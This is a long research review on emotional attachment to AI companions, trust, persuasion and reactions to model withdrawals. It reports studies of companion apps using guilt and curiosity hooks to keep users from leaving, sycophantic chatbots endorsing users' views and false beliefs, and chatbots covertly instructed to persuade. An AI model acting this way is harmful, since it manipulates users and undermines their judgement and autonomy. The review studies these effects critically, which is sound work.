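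The theory makes these outcomes likely but not certain. Some people judge themselves harshly. If Ruth distrusts her own arithmetic and double-checks it, including Ellis in her self-concept could make her check its sums more often too.

The evidence from human relationships is patchy. In the Arons' 1991 experiment, people divided money more generously with a friend than with a stranger, but giving a friend money isn't the same as excusing a friend's mistake. The best experiment on disclosure tested whether it increases overlap, rather than the reverse. Strangers who answered increasingly personal questions together reported more overlap afterwards. The hand-holding studies suggest that people are less alert to threats beside a trusted partner. The link between this effect and happier marriages was only a correlation, and nobody tested whether the women also checked what their husbands told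 them less carefully.

One Replika user whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed gave her companion the benefit of the doubt after it produced a passage of sexualised violence that left her with nightmares for several days. She attributed such remarks to "programming they don't control". But she may have excused the companion because she loved it, whether or not she saw it as part of herself.

### Trusting a chatbot with a secret or a sum

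Ruth might trust Ellis with a secret but not with a calculation. Manoli and colleagues measured both emotional trust and trust in competence in their survey of heavy users. One statement on emotional trust was about being willing to admit one's worst mistakes to the chatbot, and one on trust in competence was about taking its advice on school and work.

Replika users reported far more emotional trust than ChatGPT users (averages of 5.74 and 4.03), a difference of 1.2 standard deviations. Their trust in its competence was almost the same (4.56 and 4.49). Replika users had also chosen circles that overlapped more, so overlap may be associated with emotional trust and have little to do with trust in competence. But people had chosen their own product, and the two groups differed in other ways, such as how much of a mind they thought the chatbot had. The statement about admitting mistakes is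 also about disclosure, so we can't count emotional trust and disclosure as two separate confirmations of the theory.

Emotional trust in a chatbot may have little effect on whether people follow its advice. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 British adults whether an invented city should approve a flood-barrier budget that experts had recommended. An AI assistant then argued that the budget was too high. The more participants trusted the assistant's competence, the more likely they were to reject the budget afterwards, but emotional trust made no clear difference. Giving the assistant a warmer manner, with praise and emojis, changed neither kind of trust.

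The researchers measured trust after the decision, so people may have rated the assistant more highly because they had just followed its advice. Participants also had no relationship with the assistant and talked with it about flood barriers for only a few minutes, so emotional trust had little chance to matter.

People also rely on chatbots they don't trust. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained that AI made things up and was bad at maths, yet they used it heavily because it was always available and they could ask it questions anonymously. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Ruth may consult Ellis every night for the same reasons, so how often she asks is poor evidence of how much she trusts it, and even weaker evidence that it has become part of her self-concept.

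### Turning up the warmth

To find out what a chatbot's manner does to people, researchers have to vary the manner and leave the rest alone. Kirk and colleagues did this in two randomised trials in 2025. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers. The researchers made a steering vector, which is a list of numbers they could add to the activations at one layer of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They trained it on thousands of pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. They could then choose the dose:

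steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

At λ = 0, the model behaves as usual. At λ = 1, it jokes, expresses emotion and shows personal interest in the user, and at λ = −1, it is cold and formal. Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can undo them by asking the chatbot to behave differently. In simulations, such requests had far less effect on the steered model than on models with written instructions.

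In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 finished. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), to personal topics or debates about UK policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again roughly a month later.

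The warmer versions (λ above 0) made people sadder than the colder ones (λ below 0) did when each week's conversations ended, by 6.04 points on a 100-point scale. Kirk and colleagues call this sadness separation distress. The table gives the effects of warmth and of personal topics on the other ratings.

| Rating, out of 100 | Warmer rather than colder | Personal rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
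| Perceived understanding | +10.34 | +3.52 |
| Reliance | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Comfort with disclosure | +2.47 | +6.66 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.83 | +7.50 |
| Engaging | +7.40 | +0.55 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.44 | +2.08 |
| Helpful | +0.22 (not significant) | −4.34 |

Reliance here combines wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and having used its information or advice that week. The topic of conversation affected reliance and disclosure about three times as much as the chatbot's warmth did. Someone who spends a month discussing their marriage with a stiff chatbot may therefore come to rely on it more than someone who discusses bus fares with a warm one.

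Appeal and attachment peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, about λ = 0.5, and were lower at full strength, perhaps because people found that much eagerness off-putting in a machine. Companies' models may already be close to the peak. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models on the same scale, the median model released in 2025 matched a dose of 0.28.

The appeal of warmth also faded. After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Over the same period, separation distress rose by about two points a week. The researchers interpret this as people wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, as happens in addiction. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, and estimate that one extra person would develop it for every 23 who used a warmer version instead of a colder one.

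I would be cautious about the comparison with addiction.

The classification counted even slight upward or downward trends. Most of the rise in distress came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, and some of them may simply have been sorry that the study was ending.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for attachment in what participants did. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money, yet 44% chose to do it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a single-session trial, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the two trials.

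People felt slightly happier straight after talking with a warmer version of the chatbot, but after a month warmth had made no measurable difference to their emotional health (an estimate of 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05), loneliness or social connections. The intervals for these outcomes are narrow enough to rule out all but small average effects. Everyone in the main trial talked with an AI, so the randomised comparison cannot show whether talking with a chatbot was itself beneficial.

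We can't tell from the trial whether inclusion caused any of these effects. Participants chose a pair of circles on the IOS scale every week, but the paper's main results don't include their answers. Even if warmth had increased overlap, it could have increased disclosure in another way, such as by making the chatbot seem kind. If inclusion explained the effects, we would also expect a shared history to matter, but memory had little effect on most outcomes, even though participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them.

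### Reasons to confide

People were comfortable telling even the colder versions personal things. Comfort with disclosure averaged 68.2 out of 100 across all versions, while the other measures of attachment averaged between 41.9 and 49.5. In Zhang and colleagues' first Character.AI survey, users likewise tended to agree that they could sometimes be more personal with chatbots (5.11 out of 7).

A simple explanation is that confiding in a chatbot carries little risk. A manager told Manoli and colleagues that he asked ChatGPT about things he was too embarrassed to admit he didn't know at work. A Replika user erased a conversation that had left her heartbroken from the companion's memory, which she could hardly have done with a friend. Neither needed to see the chatbot as part of themselves to do this. If low risk is the whole explanation, Ruth should confide in an unfamiliar chatbot about as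 readily as in Ellis.

Confiding may also lead to closeness, as it did for the strangers in the 1997 experiment. Kirk and colleagues assigned topics at random, so talking about personal matters caused the extra 3.52 points of perceived understanding. Kleinert et al. (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI outperformed humans only when they labelled it as human. Companion users know they are talking to an AI, so that advantage may not extend to them.

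These studies mostly measure how comfortable people feel about disclosing, not what they disclose. In their later survey, Zhang and colleagues used three questions about comfort with sharing thoughts, feelings and experiences, which someone who discloses little can still score high on. The disclosure measures also overlap with measures of attachment. One of the attachment statements in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) is "I talk over many things with my AI companion", so a correlation between disclosure and attachment would partly result from the similarity of the questions.

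### Trusting a chatbot that agrees

Kirk and colleagues' warmer versions of the model were also more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trials used a slightly narrower range of λ. Some of the apparent effect of warmth may therefore come from the model agreeing with users.

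Agreement increases people's trust in a chatbot, even one they have just met. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 British adults spend three to five minutes discussing a topic, such as higher taxes for the rich, with a version of GPT-5. They randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against, and to sound extroverted or introverted. Participants trusted it more when it shared their opinion, and found it warmer and more competent.

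On a standardised scale, the estimated effect on trust was 0.22 when the chatbot shared the user's opinion and −0.07 when it shared the user's personality. Introverts trusted the introverted chatbot less than extroverts did, perhaps because neither the introverted user nor the chatbot kept the conversation going.

People also tend to like other people who seem to share their attitudes, though much of the evidence for this is correlational. But a person can trust a chatbot that agrees with them without feeling close to it. Someone who thinks the rich should pay more tax will naturally think that a chatbot arguing for it has good judgement. Ruth might trust Ellis for this reason after two years of hearing her own views repeated, even if her self-concept had never changed.

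Closeness may depend on a different kind of resemblance. In one experiment in *People Affiliate more with AI that Resemble to Themselves*, by Castiello and colleagues, anxious participants felt more connected to a chatbot that sounded anxious. They might feel understood by it and still prefer advice from a calmer one.

### Whether familiarity makes trust more accurate

Trusting a chatbot does more harm if users check its claims less as a result. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) report that training chatbots to sound warmer made them up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to endorse users' false beliefs. The companions that users most easily trust emotionally may therefore need the most checking.

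It isn't clear that trust reduces checking. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that earlier research assumed it does without testing this directly in everyday chatbot use, and suggests that checking may be a routine that has little to do with trust. Ruth might look up every legal deadline, no matter who told her the date, because she could lose the flat if she missed one. Agreement may matter more here too, because *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

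Inclusion could even make people rely on a chatbot less. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants made plans with the option of asking an AI for advice. Those more confident in the AI followed its advice more closely, while those more confident in their own planning followed it less. If Ruth came to count Ellis's skill at writing letters as her own, she might feel able to write the next one alone.

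Trust may also become more accurate with time. A wife of twenty years knows that her husband is honest about money but unreliable about train times, and she trusts him accordingly. Long-term users could learn a chatbot's faults in the same way. An engineering student told Manoli and colleagues that ChatGPT couldn't give accurate instructions about three-dimensional objects, which is the sort of fault people discover through use. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went on, while their ratings of the warmer versions' helpfulness held steady. They may have become less swayed by its manner, or the novelty may have worn off.

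However, knowing about a chatbot's faults or running into them doesn't always make people more careful. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow it. People who used chatbots more often reported more trust of both kinds, though they may have used them more because they already trusted them. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people who looked for information with ChatGPT reported more trust than those who used Google, despite getting inconsistent answers.

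Ruth will probably learn from experience only if she finds out when Ellis is wrong. If it gives her the wrong date for a hearing, the tribunal will soon correct her. If it wrongly tells her that her sister is jealous, she may never find out, and she may treat her sister in a way that makes the claim look true. Companion users seek a lot of advice of this second kind. Whatever Ruth learns also applies only to the model she has been using. After an update, Ellis might handle dates perfectly but make new mistakes about housing law, which she had learned not to check after two years of good answers.

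## Whether closeness makes users easier to influence

Suppose Ellis suggests that Ruth's sister is jealous of her, and a month later Ruth believes it. If Ellis gave reasons, such as the sister's remarks at a birthday lunch, they might have persuaded Ruth no matter who gave them. To show that closeness makes users easier to influence, researchers would have to find an effect that the arguments alone can't explain. Including a partner in the self could have such an effect in at least three ways.

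Ruth might adopt Ellis's opinion because it already feels like her own. Myers found that people who felt closer to another person shifted their own beliefs further towards that person's. If the same happens with chatbots, Ruth should shift her opinion more when Ellis states a view without giving reasons than when an unfamiliar chatbot does the same. A test of this should use a subject on which Ellis has no special knowledge, such as whether a painting is ugly, because it is sensible to defer to experts even when they give no reasons.

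Ruth might instead agree with Ellis because she doesn't want to damage the relationship. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites research on human relationships finding that guilt typically arises between people who are already close and makes them feel responsible for each other's well-being. If guilt explains Ruth's agreement, she should agree with Ellis in the chat but give her old opinion on an anonymous questionnaire that Ellis can't see. If Ellis's argument convinced her, she should give the new opinion in both places.

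Or Ruth might forget that an idea came from Ellis, much as people in the memory experiments by Mashek and colleagues confused themselves with someone close. She might remember Ellis's theory about her sister as her own hunch. Learning that Ellis is often wrong about people would then give her no reason to doubt it. Researchers could ask her weeks later which of several ideas had been hers, and see whether she claimed more of Ellis's ideas than another chatbot's as her own.

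### How far a stranger can persuade

Chatbots can change people's minds without having a relationship with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

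Laypeople recruited online moved opinions 4.7 points further than a chat about something unrelated did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. AI's advantage seems to come mainly from writing faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters they had coached.

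The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Groups of persuaders that made more claims changed opinions more, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Ordinary persuasion by a chatbot may depend more on how many reasons it gives than on how good they are. Slowing the AI down also made people feel less understood, so rapport may have contributed to persuasion, but their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell almost twice as much.

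A study of companions' influence needs an unfamiliar chatbot for comparison. If Ellis changed Ruth's mind about rent control, that wouldn't show that closeness mattered, because a chatbot she had never met might have done the same. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that all their persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective.

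Most of the AI's effect also wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. If Ruth had forgotten that an idea came from Ellis, we might expect its effect to last longer, or even to grow as her doubts about the source faded. The data in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), from about 50 people, show hardly any such growth. On an index of how far people's moral judgements had moved in the chatbot's direction, the average rose from 0.087 just after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later. But it also rose after a neutral chat, from −0.020 to 0.030, so the difference between the two conditions only grew from 0.107 to 0.128.

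Opinions may also be the wrong thing to measure. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to get them to sign a petition. A companion might therefore affect what its user does or buys without changing any opinion a survey would ask about.

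### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most people don't use chatbots for 14-minute debates. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The chatbots were instructed to do this only when the subject came up naturally, and at most once per conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

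The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, those shifts would have changed about 1 vote in 100 and 21 votes in 100. The estimate of 1 in 100 is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

This counts against the idea that people slowly absorb the views of any chatbot they use regularly. Weekly surveys showed that participants' opinions did not drift further as the weeks passed. The researchers also used earlier chats to estimate how many openings each person would give the chatbot to persuade them. The third expected to give the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third expected to give the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The arguments did not go entirely unnoticed, since people who received them were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying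 to persuade them.

The test was weaker than its eight-week length suggests, however. Forty per cent of people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. On average, users had three such conversations if their chatbot favoured the policy and fewer than two if it opposed it. Even among people who did hear an argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, but they had heard only a couple of passing remarks.

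Companions have far more opportunities to influence users. Ruth rarely mentions economic policy to Ellis, but she talks about her sister most weeks. Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test that was closer to this situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either favoured it or gave a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant seems to work better when it concerns the topic people are discussing.

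Participants also had little chance to form a bond. They had known the chatbot for a month when the arguments began, and their average trust in it had risen only from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The covert arguments had a larger effect on people who trusted the chatbot (0.060 standard deviations) than on those who didn't (0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The researchers reported no measure of overlap or attachment, so the experiment does not show how people respond to a companion they have loved for years.

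### When a companion doesn't want its user to leave

De Freitas and colleagues studied a more direct form of pressure in how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and said goodbye to each of six apps 200 times, after only four exchanges of messages. Five of the apps responded manipulatively to 374 of their combined 1,000 farewells. They said the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, or claimed to need the user. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 31% for Replika and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and is run for public benefit, gave no manipulative responses.

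The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 adults, who chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and said goodbye. After a polite farewell, people sent 0.23 further messages on average. When Jessie said it had one more thing to say, they sent 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16. "I exist solely for you, remember?" led to only 0.93 messages, but it still kept people longer than the polite farewell did.

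The relative increases are large partly because a polite goodbye gives people almost nothing to reply to. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people continued, but guilt and enjoyment did not.

So these tactics can work on people who have only just met the chatbot. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. This is evidence that closeness isn't required, but ten extra minutes is too little time to become close to Jessie. The promise also relies on curiosity, which has little to do with fear of damaging a relationship. Telling users that the chatbot needs them would be a better test, and the researchers expected this to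 produce little guilt in people who barely knew Jessie.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, predicts that such appeals will work better on attached users. When a companion claims to be distressed, its user may stay both to look after it and to be comforted by it. The prediction is plausible but untested. The effect also wouldn't require the companion to be part of the user's self-concept, because people can look after someone they see as separate from themselves. If Ruth stays up late because Ellis says it will be lonely, she is treating Ellis as someone with its own needs.

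This kind of pressure may also drive people away. In another experiment, people who read needy or controlling replies from an imaginary app were more likely to say they would stop using it. Replies that promised one more thing did not have this effect, so a company could use them with less risk of complaint.

### Flattery and judgement

A companion that usually agrees with its user can make her more certain of her views, though it has few chances to change them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or did not. On a seven-point scale, people whose actions were endorsed rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also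 trusted the chatbot more.

The participants had no history with the chatbot and talked to it once, for eight rounds, so flattery can affect judgement without closeness. The size of the effect may depend on what the flattering chatbot is compared with. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes a single-conversation experiment with 1,099 people that compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives. The flattering version did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blaming someone else and feeling in the right are different measures, but the result suggests caution about how far one flattering conversation distorts people's view of a quarrel.

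Flattery seems to influence people even when it doesn't make them trust the AI more. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people, some of whom saw a label warning them that the AI was flattering. Explicit labels cancelled the extra trust that flattery had produced, but people remained just as susceptible to its influence. Ruth could know that Ellis flatters her and still become more certain that she was right to shout at her landlord.

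In their longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal matter with it every other day. The usual preference for taking personal problems to friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among users of the flattering chatbot than among users of the neutral one. Users of the flattering chatbot also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice.

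The change in preference was linked to feeling understood, not to feeling more certain. Participants felt more understood over the three weeks, although the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. This is some of the best evidence that a sense of connection affects whom people ask for advice. But the researchers randomly assigned only the flattery, so people who felt understood may have differed in other ways. They also measured where people wanted to take their problems, not whether people adopted the chatbot's opinions.

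Three weeks of affirmation apparently made the flattering chatbot more attractive as an adviser, but did not significantly change how favourably users rated themselves against the average person or people they knew.

Users can make a companion less likely to disagree with them. In the research by Ibrahim and colleagues, another 500 people tried all three chatbot styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people felt less respected by an AI designed to be objective than by flattering or ordinary versions, and they trusted it less than the ordinary one. A companion chosen or adjusted for agreement would mostly keep its user's views as they are.

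### Advice from a copy of oneself

If people accept a companion's views because those views feel like their own, a chatbot built to resemble its user should be especially influential. In *Talking to an AI Mirror*, Shirvani, Liu and colleagues (2025) built "self-clones" for mental health support. Each participant first comforted a chatbot playing an imaginary friend. The researchers used the participant's messages to make another chatbot that posed as the participant's future self. One version copied only the person's way of talking, and a second also copied how they support other people. If Ruth comforts friends by listing what to do next, the second version would offer her a list.

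In an experiment with 180 people, the clones held participants' interest better and engaged them more emotionally than a chatbot with an ordinary counsellor's persona. How believable participants found the clone partly explained the effect. The researchers also report more motivation and acceptance among participants.

People may well be more receptive to advice in a style they would use themselves, perhaps because it feels like their own thought or simply because it suits them, as a list suits Ruth. A good friend who knew she liked lists would offer one too. People can also be engaged by advice without following it, and the clones posed as the user, whereas a companion is supposed to be someone else. Researchers could test the idea properly by having a clone recommend something its user would normally reject and seeing whether the familiar voice made a difference.

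### Studies that measure both closeness and influence

No study has yet shown that overlap with a chatbot mediates its influence. Mediation would mean that something such as a warmer manner increases overlap, and that this increase accounts for at least part of the chatbot's added influence. Nobody appears to have tested whether users' overlap with a companion, or their attachment to it, predicts changes in their attitudes, use of its advice or spending. Kirk and colleagues asked about both overlap and reliance, but they don't relate the two in their main results.

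In the five-day study *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day. Their closeness to it and their willingness to take its advice both rose over the sessions, but this could be because they were getting used to the chatbot. After the first session, people with personalised versions felt as close to the chatbot as people with the ordinary one but were less inclined to take its advice, so at least early on, users who feel equally close to a chatbot can differ in how easily it influences them.

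*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports a group persuasion experiment that manipulated rapport more directly. People changed their attitudes more if an AI in the same conversation accepted the argument first, and an icebreaker session beforehand strengthened the effect. This resembles the human tendency to go along with a group, and it suggests that even slight familiarity can matter. But an icebreaker is very different from a two-year relationship, and people can feel more rapport with an AI without including it more in their self-concept.

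*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that companions are probably more persuasive than other chatbots, because they may know their users intimately and their users are attached to them. The paper reasonably infers this from separate facts about persuasion and attachment, but doesn't measure it. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), which discusses chatbots and mental illness, notes that there is little direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as humanlike makes people more open to its claims. In one study it cites, people's beliefs about general knowledge shifted more when they thought the chatbot was intelligent, and whether they thought it was conscious mattered less. On questions of fact, users may therefore be influenced more by how competent a companion seems than by how conscious it seems.

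Companion users sometimes report changes in their views or confidence. One person interviewed for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) described the effect of talking to an AI as "sharpening my world views". Another had become more confident but couldn't say whether this came from the AI's constant affirmation or from working through psychological problems with it. Interviews are a poor way to find out whether users lose track of where their ideas come from, because the people most affected would be the least able to report it.

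One experiment could test all three ways inclusion might increase influence. Researchers would recruit long-term users, ask them to complete the IOS scale and the "me / not me" task, and record their opinions on several minor subjects. Each user would then hear a new opinion from their own companion or from an unfamiliar chatbot, with or without reasons. Half would give their own opinion in the chat and half in private. A month later, everyone would rate the subjects again and say where each idea had come from.

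If overlap between self and companion matters, users who scored high on it should be influenced more by their own companion than by the unfamiliar chatbot, even after the researchers account for trust in the companion's competence. The opinions would have to be harmless, such as whether to eat breakfast before or after a walk, because a successful experiment would leave some people believing something the researchers had made up, and they might remember it as their own idea.

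## How users reacted when companions were changed or withdrawn

Experiments with chatbots rarely last more than a few weeks, so most of what we know about losing a companion comes from cases where a company changed or withdrew one that people had used for months or years. Each time, some users grieved in public. They mostly wrote about losing a friend or partner, or about how badly the company had treated them. A few described something close to losing part of themselves, but nobody has counted how many.

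### Replika in 2023

Replika users had a name, "Post-update Blues", for how they felt when a routine update changed their companion's manner. According to *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023), some got the old manner back by upvoting and downvoting replies or by repeating old conversations, but the next major update reset it.

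On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data because of reports that children could reach sexual content on the app. Replika's parent company, Luka, had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic role play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with users now replied, "let's change the subject". De Freitas and colleagues report that users didn't know why the change had happened or how long it would last, and that moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let anyone who had joined before 1 February go back to the earlier version.

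To measure the reaction, the researchers collected 12,793 posts from January and February 2023, written by 3,784 users of Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. Software classified each post as positive, negative or neutral. Before 3 February, the forums had about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day. Afterwards they had 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day.

To check whether the change was seasonal, the researchers looked at the same weeks a year earlier. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 but fell by 1 point in 2022. It also fell by 4 points after Replika launched a feature called Ask Replika in June 2023, so users don't seem to dislike every update. The removal of erotic role play is by far the most likely cause of the 2023 increase. But the total number of posts also rose, from 93 to 374 a day, and the analysis didn't follow the same people over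 time. Some of the increase may therefore have come from users who rarely posted before they had a complaint.

To check what negative posts were about, two of the researchers read 100 that software had labelled as sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 connected it with changes in the user's Replika, and 40 connected it with losing that Replika altogether. The software also labelled more posts as joyful after the change, but many of these were jokes, sarcasm, fond memories or tips for getting round the filter.

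The researchers also counted posts containing particular words. Those with phrases about mental health, such as "I want to die", rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% of posts to 0.65%. Those containing "refund" rose from 3 to 321, or from 0.10% to 3.30%. Nearly everyone who wants a refund will use the word, while someone in despair may use none of the listed phrases, so these counts don't show that five times as many people wanted refunds as were in distress. Some users probably wanted a refund and also wanted their partner restored.

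### The closure of Soulmate

Replika's users could still talk to their companions after the change, but users of Soulmate, a smaller app, lost theirs completely. In late September 2023, they learned that the company behind the app had changed hands and that the app would close in a week. Futurism reports that some posted memorials on Reddit and commissioned portraits of their companions.

Banks (2024), in *Deletion, departure, death*, asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. Many had planned for the end with their companion. Most described the loss as a death, literally or metaphorically, and most coped by saving the companion's persona so they could recreate it on another platform. These two majorities must overlap, so some users called the loss a death and still tried to bring the companion back.

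Users' reactions depended partly on what they thought the companion was. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises Banks's finding that users who thought of their companion as portable could try to "reincarnate" it elsewhere, while those who thought it existed only within Soulmate grieved for something they couldn't get back. A few people in the study were merely disappointed, according to Syracuse University, where Banks works.

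### GPT-4o from August 2025 to February 2026

GPT-4o was a general-purpose model with far more users than either app. It had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI's launch presentation included a eulogy for the old model. A day later, chief executive Sam Altman said that paying users could have it back (Roth, 2025, *OpenAI brings back ChatGPT 4o after users miss parasocial relationship with it*). People missed other models too. One Reddit user wrote of GPT-4.5, "as pathetic as it sounds that was my only friend".

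Even paying users didn't always get GPT-4o after that. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. Shortly before the removal, Fortune (2026) quoted Altman as saying that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept".

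Three studies have counted what people posted about these events. The earliest, *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025), covers 150 posts from 8 and 9 August, nearly all on X. Naito judged that 78% of the 74 Japanese posts expressed attachment, for example by calling the model a friend, compared with 38% of the 76 English ones. English speakers more often joked or insulted someone. Only six posts were mainly about how well the new model performed.

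Naito attributes the difference between languages to culture, citing the theory that people in East Asia tend to see themselves in terms of their relationships and Westerners as independent individuals. If so, a chatbot may enter some people's self-concepts more easily than others'. But Naito studied how people wrote and did not measure how they saw themselves. The two groups may also have differed in age or in what they used ChatGPT for. The figures for attachment are probably too high, because Naito put each post into a single category and chose the more emotional one when a post was ambiguous.

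Lai found less attachment in a larger sample of 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read every post. About 27% described a relationship with the model, and 13% described what Lai calls instrumental dependency. One creative professional, for instance, called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". But most of that 13% appears to come from posts about feeling valued, confident or understood, which have little to do with work. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, mentioned productivity.

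Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the same hashtag, in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the final retirement in February, not at the first removal. Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify the 57,419 posts that made sense on their own. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. A post could count towards two reasons. These percentages are provisional because Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, on 200 posts, and a human reader agreed only moderately with the language models about several of the reasons.

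The table shows how common two kinds of post were in each study, as a share of all the posts analysed.

| Study | Posts analysed | Period | Relationship or attachment | Performance or usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naito | 150 | 8–9 August 2025 | 58% | 4% |
| Lai | 1,482 | 6–14 August 2025 | 27% | 4% |
| Wu | 57,419 | August 2025 to March 2026 | 15% | 12% |

The studies' results differ so much partly because they counted different things. Wu counted a relationship only when someone gave it as a reason for keeping the model, and the 12% includes praise for GPT-4o's warmth as well as its competence. Lai's 4% covers only productivity, so it leaves out people who thought GPT-5 wrote worse stories. The studies all found more posts about a relationship than about performance, but by different margins.

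### Whether the newer models were colder

Many users said that GPT-4o's successors were cold or robotic. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, using 14 scripted conversations, eight about mental health and six about companionship. They sent each script's ten messages to GPT-4o and two newer models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, five times per model. Another language model then scored the 2,100 replies.

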